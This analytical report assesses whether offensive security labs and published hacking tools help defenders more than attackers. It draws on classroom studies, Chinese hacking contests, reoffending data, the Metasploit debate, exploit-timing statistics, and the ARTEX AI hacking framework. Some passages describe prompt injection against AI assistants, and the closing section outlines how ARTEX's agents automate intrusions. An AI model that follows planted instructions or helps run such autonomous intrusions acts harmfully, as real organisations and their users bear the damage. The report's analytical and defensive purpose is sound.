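Mink's data show why self-reports are a poor substitute for a practical test. Before the course, 85% of the students called protecting their own computer important or very important, but only about 30% took precautions such as encrypting their email or making regular backups. Afterwards, students from the offensive course were more than twice as likely as the defensive group to consider their own computer insecure, but they were not clearly better at securing the computer in the practical test. Their scores for security attitudes rose more than the defensive group's, but started lower and still finished slightly lower on average.

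None of these researchers measured whether learners went on to build safer AI applications, which is the benefit that makers of AI practice labs most need to demonstrate. The older studies offer only indirect evidence of it, because finding configuration errors on a Linux computer in 2007 is a very different task from deciding which tools an AI agent should have.

### A better test for AI labs

Teachers could measure uplift by randomly assigning students to a lab or to reading, then scoring them with Hooshangi and colleagues' method. They could also compare a lab that emphasizes attacks with one that emphasizes defenses, giving every group the same number of hours. Every student would then build a small AI assistant with a few tools, such as email and a customer database, and write attacks against the other students' assistants. Running all the attacks against all the assistants would give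 each student separate scores for attack and defense.

The labs' maker would have a good reason to publish the defensive version if it raised defense scores as much as the offensive one but raised attack scores less. If only students who had practiced attacks could protect their assistants, that would support offensive labs much more strongly than any of Mink's results do.

The test would need a few changes for AI. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so teachers would have to run each attack several times. They should also include attacks by experienced testers, since a class of beginners may all overlook the same weakness. A second test some months later would show whether the skills last. Mink sent a follow-up questionnaire a few weeks after the 2008 courses, with chocolate promised as an incentive, and nearly everyone answered.

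The assistants would also have to do their ordinary work. An assistant that refuses to read email is safe from instructions hidden in email, but no company would want it. Hooshangi and colleagues dealt with this by requiring the file programs to allow every legitimate action. An AI course could do the same by giving each assistant a set of routine customer requests and subtracting points for any it fails to handle.

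## How often do trainees misuse what they learn?

Students who misuse their training rarely report it, so the malicious share of learners (m in the break-even formula) is hard to observe. At United Arab Emirates University, some of the misuse was visible on the campus network. *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes a security class there that practiced attacks in an isolated laboratory. Each time the class did so, students' laptops sent considerably more malicious packets (small units of network traffic) over the campus network.

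### A class that took its lessons outside

The attacks exploit the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), which computers on a local network use to find the machine behind an address. ARP does not check whether an answer is true, so an attacker can send false answers and receive traffic meant for someone else, either to read it or to cut off the victim's connection. Trabelsi also covered ways to detect and prevent the attacks.

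This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns what students did, not what they said they would do. The rise also recurred with each practice session. A virus or one badly behaved student might explain a single increase, but would be unlikely to cause one at every session.

However, the number of packets does not measure how many students sent them. The attacker has to keep sending false answers because the victims' computers keep correcting themselves, so one student who leaves a program running for an afternoon can produce thousands of packets. The rise could have come from most of the class or from two or three students. To estimate m, the university would need to count the laptops that sent false answers and compare that count with the count for similar students who were not taking the course.

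The timing suggests experiment or mischief more than planned crime, since a student who wanted to steal passwords would have good reason to continue between sessions. Some students may have been repeating an exercise or have forgotten to stop a program. But curiosity doesn't make such a test harmless or legal, because on a shared network the test can intercept the messages of people who never agreed to take part.

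The same tension appears in the group's later work. In *Using network packet generators and snort rules* (2013), Trabelsi and Alketbi taught four denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, and a tool for detecting them. They report a significant improvement in student performance and "a major ethical concern". *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016) combines logs of students' malicious activity with a student survey and finds "potentially a high risk of inappropriate and illegal behavior". This judgment about risk doesn't show how many students misbehave.

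Even so, the researchers recommend that students practice attacking as well as defending. They make the familiar argument that defenders need to understand attacks, and add that schools can reduce the risk of misuse. In *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, Trabelsi, McCoey and Wang repeat the warning about misuse but strongly recommend offensive exercises alongside ethical practice. In *Teaching DNS Spoofing Attack Using a Hands-on Cybersecurity Approach*, Trabelsi, Parambil and colleagues (2024) still argue for teaching both attack and defense.

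Their position is reasonable, but they are weighing better course results against malicious traffic, and the two can't be measured in the same unit. Some of their proposed precautions also aim to reduce the school's liability, which doesn't necessarily reduce harm. A signed code of conduct, for example, might protect a university in court without stopping anyone from misusing what they learn. Pike (2013) looked beyond classroom ethics lessons for ways to keep students of ethical hacking from committing crimes.

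One technical response was a virtual laboratory called DoS-VLab. According to *Virtualization based ethical educational platform*, students practiced more in it, needed fewer training hours and completed more of the exercises. But Trabelsi's class already had an isolated laboratory, and the trouble began when students tried the technique outside it. Similarly, running AI Goat on a laptop contains the practice attacks but doesn't stop the learner from using the same techniques elsewhere.

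Even a high rate of this kind of misuse might matter little to the break-even estimate. In the invented base case, one attacker does 50 times as much harm as one defender prevents, which puts break-even at 0.4% of learners. If the typical misuser only annoys classmates and does a tenth as much harm as a defender prevents, break-even rises to about 67%. If a survey counts pranksters as malicious, the estimate therefore has to use the harm done by pranksters, not professional criminals.

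Teachers of AI courses would also struggle to repeat Trabelsi's measurement. False ARP answers stand out on a local network, but an injected instruction looks like ordinary text and may go to a company whose systems the university can't monitor.

### Serious attackers with formal training

Salt Typhoon is at the other extreme. This Chinese hacking operation broke into more than 80 telecommunications companies worldwide, collected calls and texts between US presidential candidates, and got into the systems that telecom companies use for lawful wiretaps. SentinelOne's *Malicious Apprentice* traces two people connected with the operation, Qiu Daibing and Yu Yang, to a 2012 student contest held by the Cisco Networking Academy, a training program run by the network-equipment maker Cisco. Yu's team came second in Sichuan province, and Qiu's came first there and third nationally.

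SentinelOne considers it almost certain that the contestants and the company owners are the same people. The identification rests mostly on names. Yu Yang is a common name, but Qiu Daibing is rare. SentinelOne multiplied the frequencies of Qiu's surname (0.27%) and given name (0.000845%) and estimated that China has about 3,194 people called Qiu Daibing. But those percentages imply only about 32 people in a population of 1.4 billion, so the match is stronger than SentinelOne thought. A LinkedIn profile also places a Qiu Daibing at the right university, though it lists a different employer with a similar name.

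The academy's contribution is much less clear. It taught students to use Cisco products, including some that Salt Typhoon later exploited, but not to attack them. At least 13 years passed between the contest and the government advisory that named the pair's companies, and the pair could have learned a great deal elsewhere in that time. If the course did help them, a ban on offensive labs would not have prevented it.

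The academy has trained more than 200,000 students in China. Two known attackers among them would be 0.001%, but this is a minimum, because SentinelOne has no doubt that other graduates have also attacked Cisco products. It also says that the vast majority of graduates do not, and that the program itself is no cause for concern.

Tracing the backgrounds of known attackers can't show how often trainees become attackers, because that rate also depends on how many people took the training. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attackers had taken a particular course. That would be 0.9% of its students if 100,000 people took the course, but 0.009% if ten million did. People who break into telecom networks need to know networking, and a course with 200,000 students is a likely place to learn it.

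The attackers whose backgrounds investigators can find are also a biased sample. Investigators can trace people who register companies under their own names, file patents or enter contests, but they miss attackers who learned alone and left no public record. Studying the backgrounds of known attackers therefore probably overstates the importance of formal training.

### When the organizer does the recruiting

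Whether training leads to attacks can depend on who is watching the trainees. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) identified 129 Chinese hacking contests since 2004, 54 of which recur every year. Sponsors include the education ministry, the police, the military and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Most recurring contests attract a few hundred to two thousand participants a year, but the Wangding Cup, run by the police ministry, has drawn more than 35,000.

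These figures count entries, not individuals. Cary and Benincasa give the example of a ten-student team that replaces two graduates with two newcomers. Over two years, twelve people took part, but the attendance figures show twenty. Adding up entries would overstate the number of trainees and understate any rate of misuse.

Several contests identify promising recruits. A bureau of China's Ministry of State Security helped found the Information Security Ironman Triathlon, which sent 90 students to a three-month closed training camp in its first edition in 2016. A committee then recommended students to companies in an industry association. Since 2024, semifinalists have also gone into a national talent database. The claim that the contest leads to espionage work is partly inferred from who runs it. Cary and Benincasa say that governments also use such contests to find regulators and defenders.

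The evidence for Hainan University is more direct. In *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)*, Cary (2024) says that APT40, a hacking group tied to the Chinese state, used contests there to recruit hackers and obtain software flaws.

In other cases, the contest itself may have been the attack. Cary (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described a 2015 contest at Southeast University in which a professor offered students points for trying to break into a US defense contractor's network. Technical evidence linked the professor, the contest and the attempted intrusion, but Cary also suggested that the professor might have been using university equipment to assist a separate operation. Cary and Benincasa later said the evidence that the contest targeted the company was circumstantial.

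Cary and Benincasa also suspect that the Zhujian Cup, which 200 students from 29 universities entered at the end of 2023, involved attacking a real target. Entrants had to fill in a political background form, promise secrecy, and promise to help delete any data they acquired and any backdoors they left on the target. An ordinary CTF contest takes place on a practice network, where there would be no stolen data to delete. Cary and Benincasa acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof.

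If they are right, nearly all of those students would have taken part in an intrusion, perhaps without knowing whose system it was, so how many were malicious is the wrong question. An average across all contests would hide the difference between such a contest and one where students attack only practice machines.

Organizers may also learn from the practice they host. Beijing Integrity Tech supplied the practice networks for at least 26 of the recurring contests. In 2024 the FBI took control of a network of hijacked devices that it said the company ran. Cary and Benincasa think records of how contestants attack and defend probably helped the company's operations, though they don't know how much.

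A hosted practice platform could help attackers find recruits, even if its exercises taught users nothing new. CTFWar, a Chinese training site, keeps profiles of users' skills, points and contest histories, which its operator could use to pick recruits. A downloadable lab carries less of this risk because its maker doesn't see who solves it. The break-even formula doesn't include recruitment.

### Can legal practice draw offenders away?

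Publishing a lab might also reduce attacks, if people who would have practiced on real systems use it instead. Police programs for young offenders are the closest available test of this idea. In the UK, police can refer people who show signs of computer crime to Cyber Choices, which teaches them the legal limits and points them toward lawful ways to use their skills.

The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) is the first evaluation of reoffending across the whole program. The agency matched 1,041 people, referred for suspected computer crime between December 2017 and April 2025, to police records up to September 2025. Six of them (0.58%) had a proven computer-misuse offense after referral, and 144 (13.8%) had a proven offense of any kind, so almost all the proven reoffending was of other kinds.

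The agency concludes that cyber reoffending, at 0.58%, was about half the benchmark rate of 1.14%, but this comparison is weak. The confidence interval for the program's rate runs from 0.3% to 1.3%, which includes the benchmark. The benchmark also comes from teenagers in the general population who reported their own repeated offending, whereas the program's figure counts only proven offenses and may miss many that nobody detected. But people referred by the police are probably more likely to offend than the average teenager. These biases work in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger.

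For crime of any kind, the agency used a national benchmark of 29.35%, a simple average of the adult and juvenile rates. Since 842 of the 1,041 participants were under 18, a weighted average would be about 31.5%, which would make the program look slightly better. But the agency doesn't claim that the program caused the low rates. It had no matched comparison group, didn't adjust for differences in risk, and counted some early referrals as having received help without confirmation that they had.

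A randomized trial in another field shows that a national benchmark can be misleading. The charity We Are With You (2026) randomly assigned 364 young people involved with drugs to a full program or to one session of basic advice. Those who received the full program did slightly worse on reoffending than those who got only advice. But the whole group reoffended at a rate of 26%, against a national benchmark of 32.5%, so a comparison with the benchmark alone would have suggested that the program worked.

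*An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) compared the UK's workshops with police visits and warning letters. The researchers wrote to 182 recipients and got usable answers from 23. Reported offending fell after contact with the police, but people who had attended workshops did not report significantly less offending than those who hadn't. The fall could partly reflect growing older or reluctance to admit recent crimes. People who had stopped offending may also have been more willing to reply. Bada and colleagues recommend a randomized trial.

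The evidence is thinner for Hack_Right, a Dutch program that places young offenders with cybersecurity companies and other organizations. Researchers interviewed 28 people about its first 14 pilots. According to The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right*, the program was still under development, its content varied by participant, and participants were more critical of it than the people running it were. *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers* describes the study as an evaluation of the program's theory and delivery, so the study can't show whether participants committed fewer crimes.

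Bada and colleagues' findings on how people started are more useful for judging labs. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Sixteen of the 23 had become involved through their own research and ten through friends they met in online games, while only three mentioned school. Thirteen had done it for fun, twelve for the challenge, ten to improve their skills and only two for money.

Those motives are encouraging for people who publish labs, because a lab can offer fun, challenge and practice without a victim. But a lab might not have been enough for these respondents. Some also wanted revenge or a sense of belonging, and the most common offense was knocking online services offline, for which attacking a private chatbot is a poor substitute. "Own research" may also have included public tutorials or practice labs, so training material may have played a part even though few respondents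 cited school.

Diversion could still change the break-even calculation considerably. Suppose a lab made its malicious learners 10% more harmful but drew one in ten of them into legal work. Their total harm would then be 99% of what it was before (0.9 × 1.1). Both numbers are invented, and none of the evaluations measured either effect.

### The inputs that are still missing

The available counts of offenders and trainees don't match well enough to estimate m by dividing the first by the second. The UK program's 1,077 referrals are 0.17% of WebGoat's roughly 634,000 downloads, but the referrals come from one country and the downloads from anywhere, one person may have downloaded WebGoat several times, and nobody knows whether any of the people referred had used it.

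The definition of an offender matters even more. *Cyber Choices*, an article for schools by Hammond, a British police officer, cites a 2024 National Crime Agency finding that one in five children aged 10 to 16 do something illegal online. Across the UK that would be roughly a million children, about a thousand times the number of people referred in more than seven years. Hammond's examples range from using card details saved on someone else's account to breaking into a protected server.

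| Published figure | Group | What counts as misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (2 of more than 200,000) | Cisco academy students in China, from SentinelOne | Known link to Salt Typhoon |
| 0.58% (6 of 1,041) | People referred to the UK program, from the National Crime Agency | Proven computer-misuse offense after referral |
| 20% | Children aged 10 to 16, from Hammond | Any illegal activity online |
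| 30% (6 of 20) | People who had received a police intervention, from Bada and colleagues | Any self-reported harmful activity afterward, including cheating in games |

The highest figure in this table is about 30,000 times the lowest. The break-even rates in the invented cases earlier ranged from 0.04% to 3.8%, so someone could pick a figure from the table to support either side in any of those cases. None of the figures is an estimate of m for a practice lab, and only the first is about people who took a particular training program.

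Harm per attacker is just as uncertain, because the teenager who disconnects a rival in an online game and the operator who taps a telecom network each count as one offender. These studies also don't show the attackers' uplift, u_a, because no one knows what Qiu and Yu, or the students in Trabelsi's class, could have done without the course.

Hosted training platforms could estimate the rate of misuse more closely than anyone has so far. With learners' consent, a platform could match its accounts to police records, as the National Crime Agency did with its referrals, and compare its learners with people of similar age and skill who had applied but not yet started. This would still miss undetected crimes, and people planning to break the law might refuse consent. The method would not work for a lab that anyone can download without an account, because no one could list its learners.

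## Whom did published hacking tools and exploit code help?

Investigators can rarely tell whether an intruder trained in a practice lab, but they can often recognize the software the intruder used. They can also see when attacks on a particular flaw began. Published attack tools and exploit code therefore provide more evidence than labs do about who benefits from a release. That evidence counts against publication mainly when exploit code comes out before users have a fix.

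### From Metasploit to the argument of 2019

HD Moore created Metasploit in 2003 as a free framework for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. The user chooses an exploit to enter the target and a payload to run once inside, and Metasploit combines them. Without it, both testers and intruders would have to write much of this code by hand. In *Shattered Windows*, Rich (2013) noted that new exploits typically became Metasploit modules very quickly, sometimes within hours. Rich also repeated Josh Corman's 2011 "law" that "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit."

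The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and sells a commercial version alongside the free one, which now has more than 2,000 exploits. Other companies were less comfortable publishing attack tools. A Santa Clara University ethics case describes Meatpistol, which Salesforce's attack team built to produce new forms of malicious code in seconds instead of days. The team wanted to publish it so that other researchers could improve it. Just before the DefCon hacking conference, an executive forbade the release and then told the team to cancel its talk, but the team gave the talk anyway.

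In 2019 Andrew Thompson, who worked for the incident-response company Mandiant, argued that the unrestricted release of offensive security tools does more harm than good. He objected to putting the tools on the public internet, not to testing systems by attacking them. The reasoning, as daniel-infosec explains it in *Adding to the Dialogue*, is that attackers have limited time and money, and free tools leave them more of both for break-ins. Thompson cited real intrusions as evidence, including some by APT33, a hacking group that used Metasploit and two other public tools.

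Defenders had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive. But Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at Mandiant, argued in *Security community tools help intruders* that testers and researchers who published tools were doing attackers' research and development for them and raising defenders' costs. One reason is that a release gives every criminal group an ability that only a few may have had before. Another is that a defender who finds a public tool on the network learns little about who put it there.

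Thompson and Bejtlich knew the subject from incident response, where investigators see the attacks that succeeded. Their case files would not include break-ins that testers prevented by finding the weakness first.

### The replies

Testers answered that they need the tools. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a reply to Thompson, argues that organizations use them to check whether their systems are vulnerable and their alarms work, and that restricting them would hurt the weakest organizations most. Bejtlich accepts that such tests happen regularly and do some good. But criminals can download the same tool and attack the same company, perhaps before it has paid for a test.

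In *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Miessler thinks that who benefits from published hacking tools depends on whether the people under attack can learn and improve. Many can't. Miessler quotes a tweet about a 2018 Gartner survey of 3,160 organizations with a chief information officer, 35% of which had no cybersecurity staff. A new testing tool doesn't help these organizations directly, but they might benefit if their antivirus vendor studies it.

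Another objection to Thompson is that capable attackers would build their own tools. daniel-infosec considers this the best objection, but answers that the attackers would then have to pay for the work. The objection also applies only to groups with good programmers. Bejtlich doubts that it applies even to all of those, because by 2019 public researchers were as good as many top groups or better.

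Tool makers also argued that secrecy fails. According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, the makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, vet their buyers, yet most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet run pirated copies. Even the US National Security Agency lost control of its tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published. These cases show that tools get out despite restrictions, but a restriction that delays this by two years still gives defenders that time. The paper counts the Shadow Brokers' release as good for security because software makers fixed the flaws and learned to recognize the tools, though it concedes that criminals reused some of the techniques in large attacks.

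In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), scriptjunkie lists as a benefit that people without money or connections can learn from shared code and show their ability by publishing their own. daniel-infosec agrees that restrictions would keep newcomers out, but regards that as partly a good thing, as with medicines that only a doctor may prescribe. That comparison assumes a recognized way to qualify, but daniel-infosec also points out that anyone can call themselves an offensive security professional. Restrictions would therefore come before there was a fair way to qualify for access.

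Finally, public tools are easier to detect, since security companies can study them and write rules to flag them. This is consistent with Bejtlich's complaint about identifying the attacker, because a defender may recognize Metasploit at once without knowing who is using it.

### Which tools did attackers adopt?

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, complained in *VB2020* (2020) that there was very little evidence for either side, and produced some by mapping which attackers used which public tools. Many of these tools are pieces of code that attackers build into their own malware, where they are hard to see. Litvak turned dozens of them into searchable code patterns and looked for matches in Intezer's malware database. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) puts the total at 80 projects checked this way plus 29 scripts added from published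 reports, while ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) puts it at 129 tools.

Attackers of every kind, from petty criminals to government groups, used published hacking tools. The most popular were programs for controlling a computer remotely and code for hiding one program inside another's memory. Remote-control programs include most of what an intruder needs after getting in, and Litvak particularly doubted whether publishing them does any good.

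Attackers rarely used tools that took real understanding to operate, even obviously powerful ones. They also avoided public tools for stealing passwords, and Litvak attributed this to better tools being available on criminal forums. That explanation supports the argument that attackers would have managed without the public tools, but only for stealing passwords.

Skill also affected how attackers used what they found. Litvak describes some attackers who pasted in code they barely understood, others who adapted it, and a top tier who used it selectively. Turla, one of the more sophisticated groups, used Metasploit for its first entry into a network. If the attempt failed, the defenders would find only a tool that anyone might have used. Turla benefited from this even though it could certainly have written its own tool, so the fact that attackers would have built a tool anyway doesn't show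 that releasing it was harmless.

The map shows that attackers used public code, but not how many of these intrusions would have failed, or started later, without it. Litvak could also find public code more easily than private code, because the public code was available to search for. Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* reports that references to public tools in security companies' reports have risen steadily since 2015, but this could partly reflect a growing number of reports.

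Litvak's method also helped defenders. Intezer searched for one public memory-hiding library and found many samples from the Lazarus group that antivirus programs had almost entirely missed. Litvak remained undecided on the overall question and told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits of public tools was missing.

### When exploit code comes out before the fix

The most-quoted figures come from Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021). Kenna, which sold companies software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Kenna also supplied data from nearly 500 organizations with 13 million machines, and Fortinet, which sells firewalls, contributed records of attacks. The study covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020.

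Exploit code was available for 6.5% of the flaws, and attackers had used 3.7%. Only 1.3% fell into both groups, so about two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code. Even so, attackers were recorded using 20% of the flaws that had code and only about 2.6% of the others.

The difference in volume was larger. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread across six times as many organizations. Bellis, who co-founded Kenna, says in *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* (2021) that flaws with published code accounted for about 85% of all exploitation. This roughly fits the other figures. If a third of attacked flaws have published code and each draws 15 times as much activity as a flaw without it, they account for about 88% of the activity.

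Kenna Security also compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose code came out after it. When the code came first, attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier. Bellis calls this a head start of nearly 100 days over defenders, but it is a difference between two groups of flaws. Kenna also warns against relying on the exact number, because it grows with the length of the study. An earlier volume, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, found a difference of 47 days, using 473 exploited flaws from 2019.

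People who publish early often say that it pushes companies to repair their systems. The data don't support that. This table combines Kenna's figures with those in SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*:

| Measure | Code before patch | Code after patch |
|---|---|---|
| Systems repaired after 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Systems repaired after 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
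| Average time to repair (approximate) | 63 days | 53 days |
| Time until half were repaired | 112 days | 97 days |
| Median wait for a detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

Repair is slightly worse in every comparison when exploit code is published early. The gap is much larger for signatures, the rules that security software uses to recognize an attack. Kenna suspects that early release disrupts the cooperation between researchers and companies that normally gets signatures ready on time.

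In the break-even formula, a release that made no difference to defenders would have a u_d of zero, so even one malicious user would make it harmful. But repair speed is only one possible benefit. The comparison also covers only early and later code, so it can't show what would happen if no code were published. Kenna nevertheless suggests that publishing exploits at any time helps attackers more than defenders. Its evidence on timing doesn't support so broad a claim, and in the earlier volume defenders seemed to gain momentum when the code was published after the patch.

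### Would attackers have chosen the same flaws anyway?

A flaw that gives full control of a widely used product will attract both researchers who want to publish and criminals who want to break in, so it would have more exploit code and more attacks even if neither affected the other. Kenna says it ruled out all other explanations for the earlier attacks, but it tested only faster repair and earlier detection.

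Some flaws need no exploit code, so Kenna repeated its comparison of attack volume using only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely. The gap grew from 15-fold to nearly 30-fold. Narrowing the comparison made the groups more alike in the kind of flaw, but not in how many people use the product or how easy the flaw is to exploit.

An invented example shows how much popularity might explain. Suppose that publishing code has no effect, and that flaws in popular products attract 30 times as many attacks as other flaws. If 80% of the flaws with published code were in popular products, but only 2% of those without, the flaws with code would still attract about 15 times as many attacks on average. A split that lopsided seems unlikely. If the shares were 60% and 20% instead, popularity alone would produce a gap of 2.7 times, leaving a factor of about 5.5 for other causes.

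Detection could be one of those causes. Security companies may write better rules for detecting attacks on a flaw when they can study its exploit code, and they would then see more of those attacks. Kenna tested whether rules come earlier when exploit code is published early, but not whether flaws with no public code get worse rules or none.

The 98-day figure may arise because early attacks lead to the early release of exploit code, rather than the reverse. Criminals sometimes attack zero-days, and exploit code may become public because someone has caught them doing so. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Charrier and Weiner of 138 flaws from 2023 that attackers had used, 97 of them as zero-days. Publishing code after disclosure can't have caused the first attacks on those 97.

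Kenna sells advice on which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers believe that published exploit code is an important warning sign. The raw comparison could still be right, and the warning could help companies decide what to patch whether or not publication causes the attacks. But researchers deciding whether to publish exploit code need to know whether publication causes attacks.

### Earlier attacks, but perhaps not more of them

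Academic researchers had studied attacks after disclosure well before Kenna did. Mitra and Ransbotham, in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws that became public at once with flaws that their discoverers had disclosed only to a limited group. According to Bhattacharya's course summary, the data were intrusion alerts from a security provider's clients in 2006 and 2007. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more organizations. The effect was larger when many other flaws were disclosed around the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff.

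Mitra and Ransbotham found no change in the total number of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-fold effect. They studied disclosure, which may or may not include exploit code, and attacks have changed since 2007. But their result is another reason to trust the evidence on timing more than the evidence on volume.

Earlier attacks can do more damage, even if their number stays the same, because more systems are still vulnerable. When exploit code was released before a patch, Kenna found that 53.7% of systems were still vulnerable after three months and 32.2% after a year. A randomly chosen system would therefore be about 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable at three months as at twelve.

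Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly any attempt to connect to one is suspicious. Flaws with a patch drew more attacks on average than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. A patch can therefore help attackers too, since it may show them where the flaw was.

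Their other results complicate the case against disclosure. Attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until publication and then fell quickly. Patching a flaw that was already public also reduced attacks. The results on secret flaws rest on few cases: only 38 of the 328 flaws were secret at the start, and five at the end. Honeypots also miss attackers who target a particular company.

Dangerous flaws attract everyone, but comparing the same flaw before and after disclosure avoids much of that problem. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bilge and Dumitras did this for 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret, with data from 11 million computers. They found that the secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and that the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. That increase is the extreme case among only 18 flaws, and the disclosure may have included more than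 exploit code. Still, the flaws were just as dangerous the day before disclosure, so danger alone can't explain the rise.

### What newer data add

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes exploit code and real attacks as "only loosely linked". Many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked, and many attackers use unpublished code. Attackers may also act before a flaw is disclosed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that GreyNoise, which sells data on such activity, found that attacks surged a median of 11 days before disclosure.

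The best new evidence that published exploit code helps defenders is in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), which describes Encore, a system that turns such code into rules for finding attacks in a company's records. Of the 45 flaws examined in detail, 33 had public Python exploit code a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule. During those three weeks, attackers could use working code that no published rule would catch, but defenders with a system like Encore could have quickly turned the same code into rules of their own.

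Criminals still adopt new testing tools quickly. LinuxInsider reports that Russian-linked groups, including the ransomware gangs Akira and Fog, have started using AdaptixC2, a fairly new free tool for controlling computers after a break-in. Litvak found that attackers liked this kind of tool most.

Some researchers have begun to keep their work private because AI models are trained on what they publish. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* expects the most advanced techniques to disappear from public view. Professional testers would benefit because their methods would work for longer. IBM says newcomers would find it harder to get started, and security companies that relied on public research for their detection rules would have to pay for private partnerships. Tool makers predicted these problems in 2019.

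### Who can repair fastest?

Publication helps defenders more when they can act on it quickly. Kenna Security found that organizations repaired half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took about 900 days for Linux and SAP products. Repairs to Google and Microsoft products stayed ahead of attacks throughout the two-year study, while repairs to Siemens and WordPress products were ahead in only three of the 24 months. The differences in repair time between products are far larger than the ten days between early and late exploit code.

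Bellis describes a case in which publishing an exploit helped criminals fix their own software. In January 2021 the security company BitDefender published a free tool that exploited a mistake in the DarkSide gang's ransomware, so that victims could recover their files without paying. The gang corrected the mistake by the next day. Two other researchers had been quietly offering victims the same help. In May, DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a major US fuel pipeline and paid $4.4 million. Bellis thinks keeping the mistake secret would most likely have reduced the damage, but that is a guess, since the gang might have found it anyway in those four months.

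### What carries over to practice labs

Kenna's finding about early exploit code applies least to labs built around an invented shop, which has no customers to attack and no patch to wait for. But the evidence on timing applies fully to a lab that reproduces a real flaw while users are still exposed, because that lab amounts to published exploit code with lessons added.

Prompt injection falls somewhere between the two, because the method may also work on real products that have no complete fix. In that sense, every prompt-injection lab is like exploit code released before a patch. However, early exploit code does harm by making a secret public sooner, and the basic methods of prompt injection are already public, so another beginner's lab reveals little that is new.

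Litvak's results suggest that most intruders would ignore a lab and take any attack tool that came with it. The intruders preferred kits they could use without much understanding, whereas labs are meant to teach. By this standard, an agentic offensive framework such as ARTEX is much closer to Metasploit than to WebGoat. Lab makers could therefore remove a good part of the risk by leaving out bundled attack tools such as OpenA2A's HackMyAgent.

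But Litvak could only find attackers who reused code. Similarly, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, could identify Metasploit activity in four years of honeypot records because the tool leaves recognizable traces. Skills learned in a practice lab leave no such traces, so neither study would have shown it if hundreds of intruders had learned their methods that way. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that labs are safe. It is also a disadvantage for defenders, who can't write a detection rule based on what an intruder has learned.

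The argument about newcomers is stronger for labs than for attack tools. A student can learn how an attack works, and demonstrate it, without receiving software that works against a real company. This would matter more if advanced research became private, as IBM expects, or if tool makers restricted access to their software. Labs also meet Miessler's condition more easily. A company with no security staff can do little about a new attack tool, but a developer who has just seen their AI assistant follow a planted instruction can remove its permission to delete records the same day.

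## What happened after the ARTEX hacking framework was published?

A developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Criminals and state-backed hackers were using it within weeks. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies are still in use. ARTEX users can describe a goal in ordinary language and leave most of the steps to AI agents, whereas Metasploit and most of the other tools that people argued about in 2019 required the user to direct each step of an intrusion.

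Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how ARTEX works. The user names a target and an objective. A planner agent divides the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with existing security tools, and everything they find goes into a shared graph of linked records. ARTEX contains no AI model of its own, so the user must connect one, such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT.

### From release to withdrawal

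YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) gives the release date as July 26, based on research by the internet-scanning company Censys. Autumn-27 already had an audience from an earlier scanning program, and ARTEX collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks) within ten weeks. The FBI's November 13 notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dates malicious use to at least August, so attackers adopted it within about five weeks of its release.

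The largest documented campaign began with an attack on ConnectWise, a supplier of software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX to speed up the attack, then targeted ConnectWise's customers. According to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, the campaign reached more than 2,250 customer accounts at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute.

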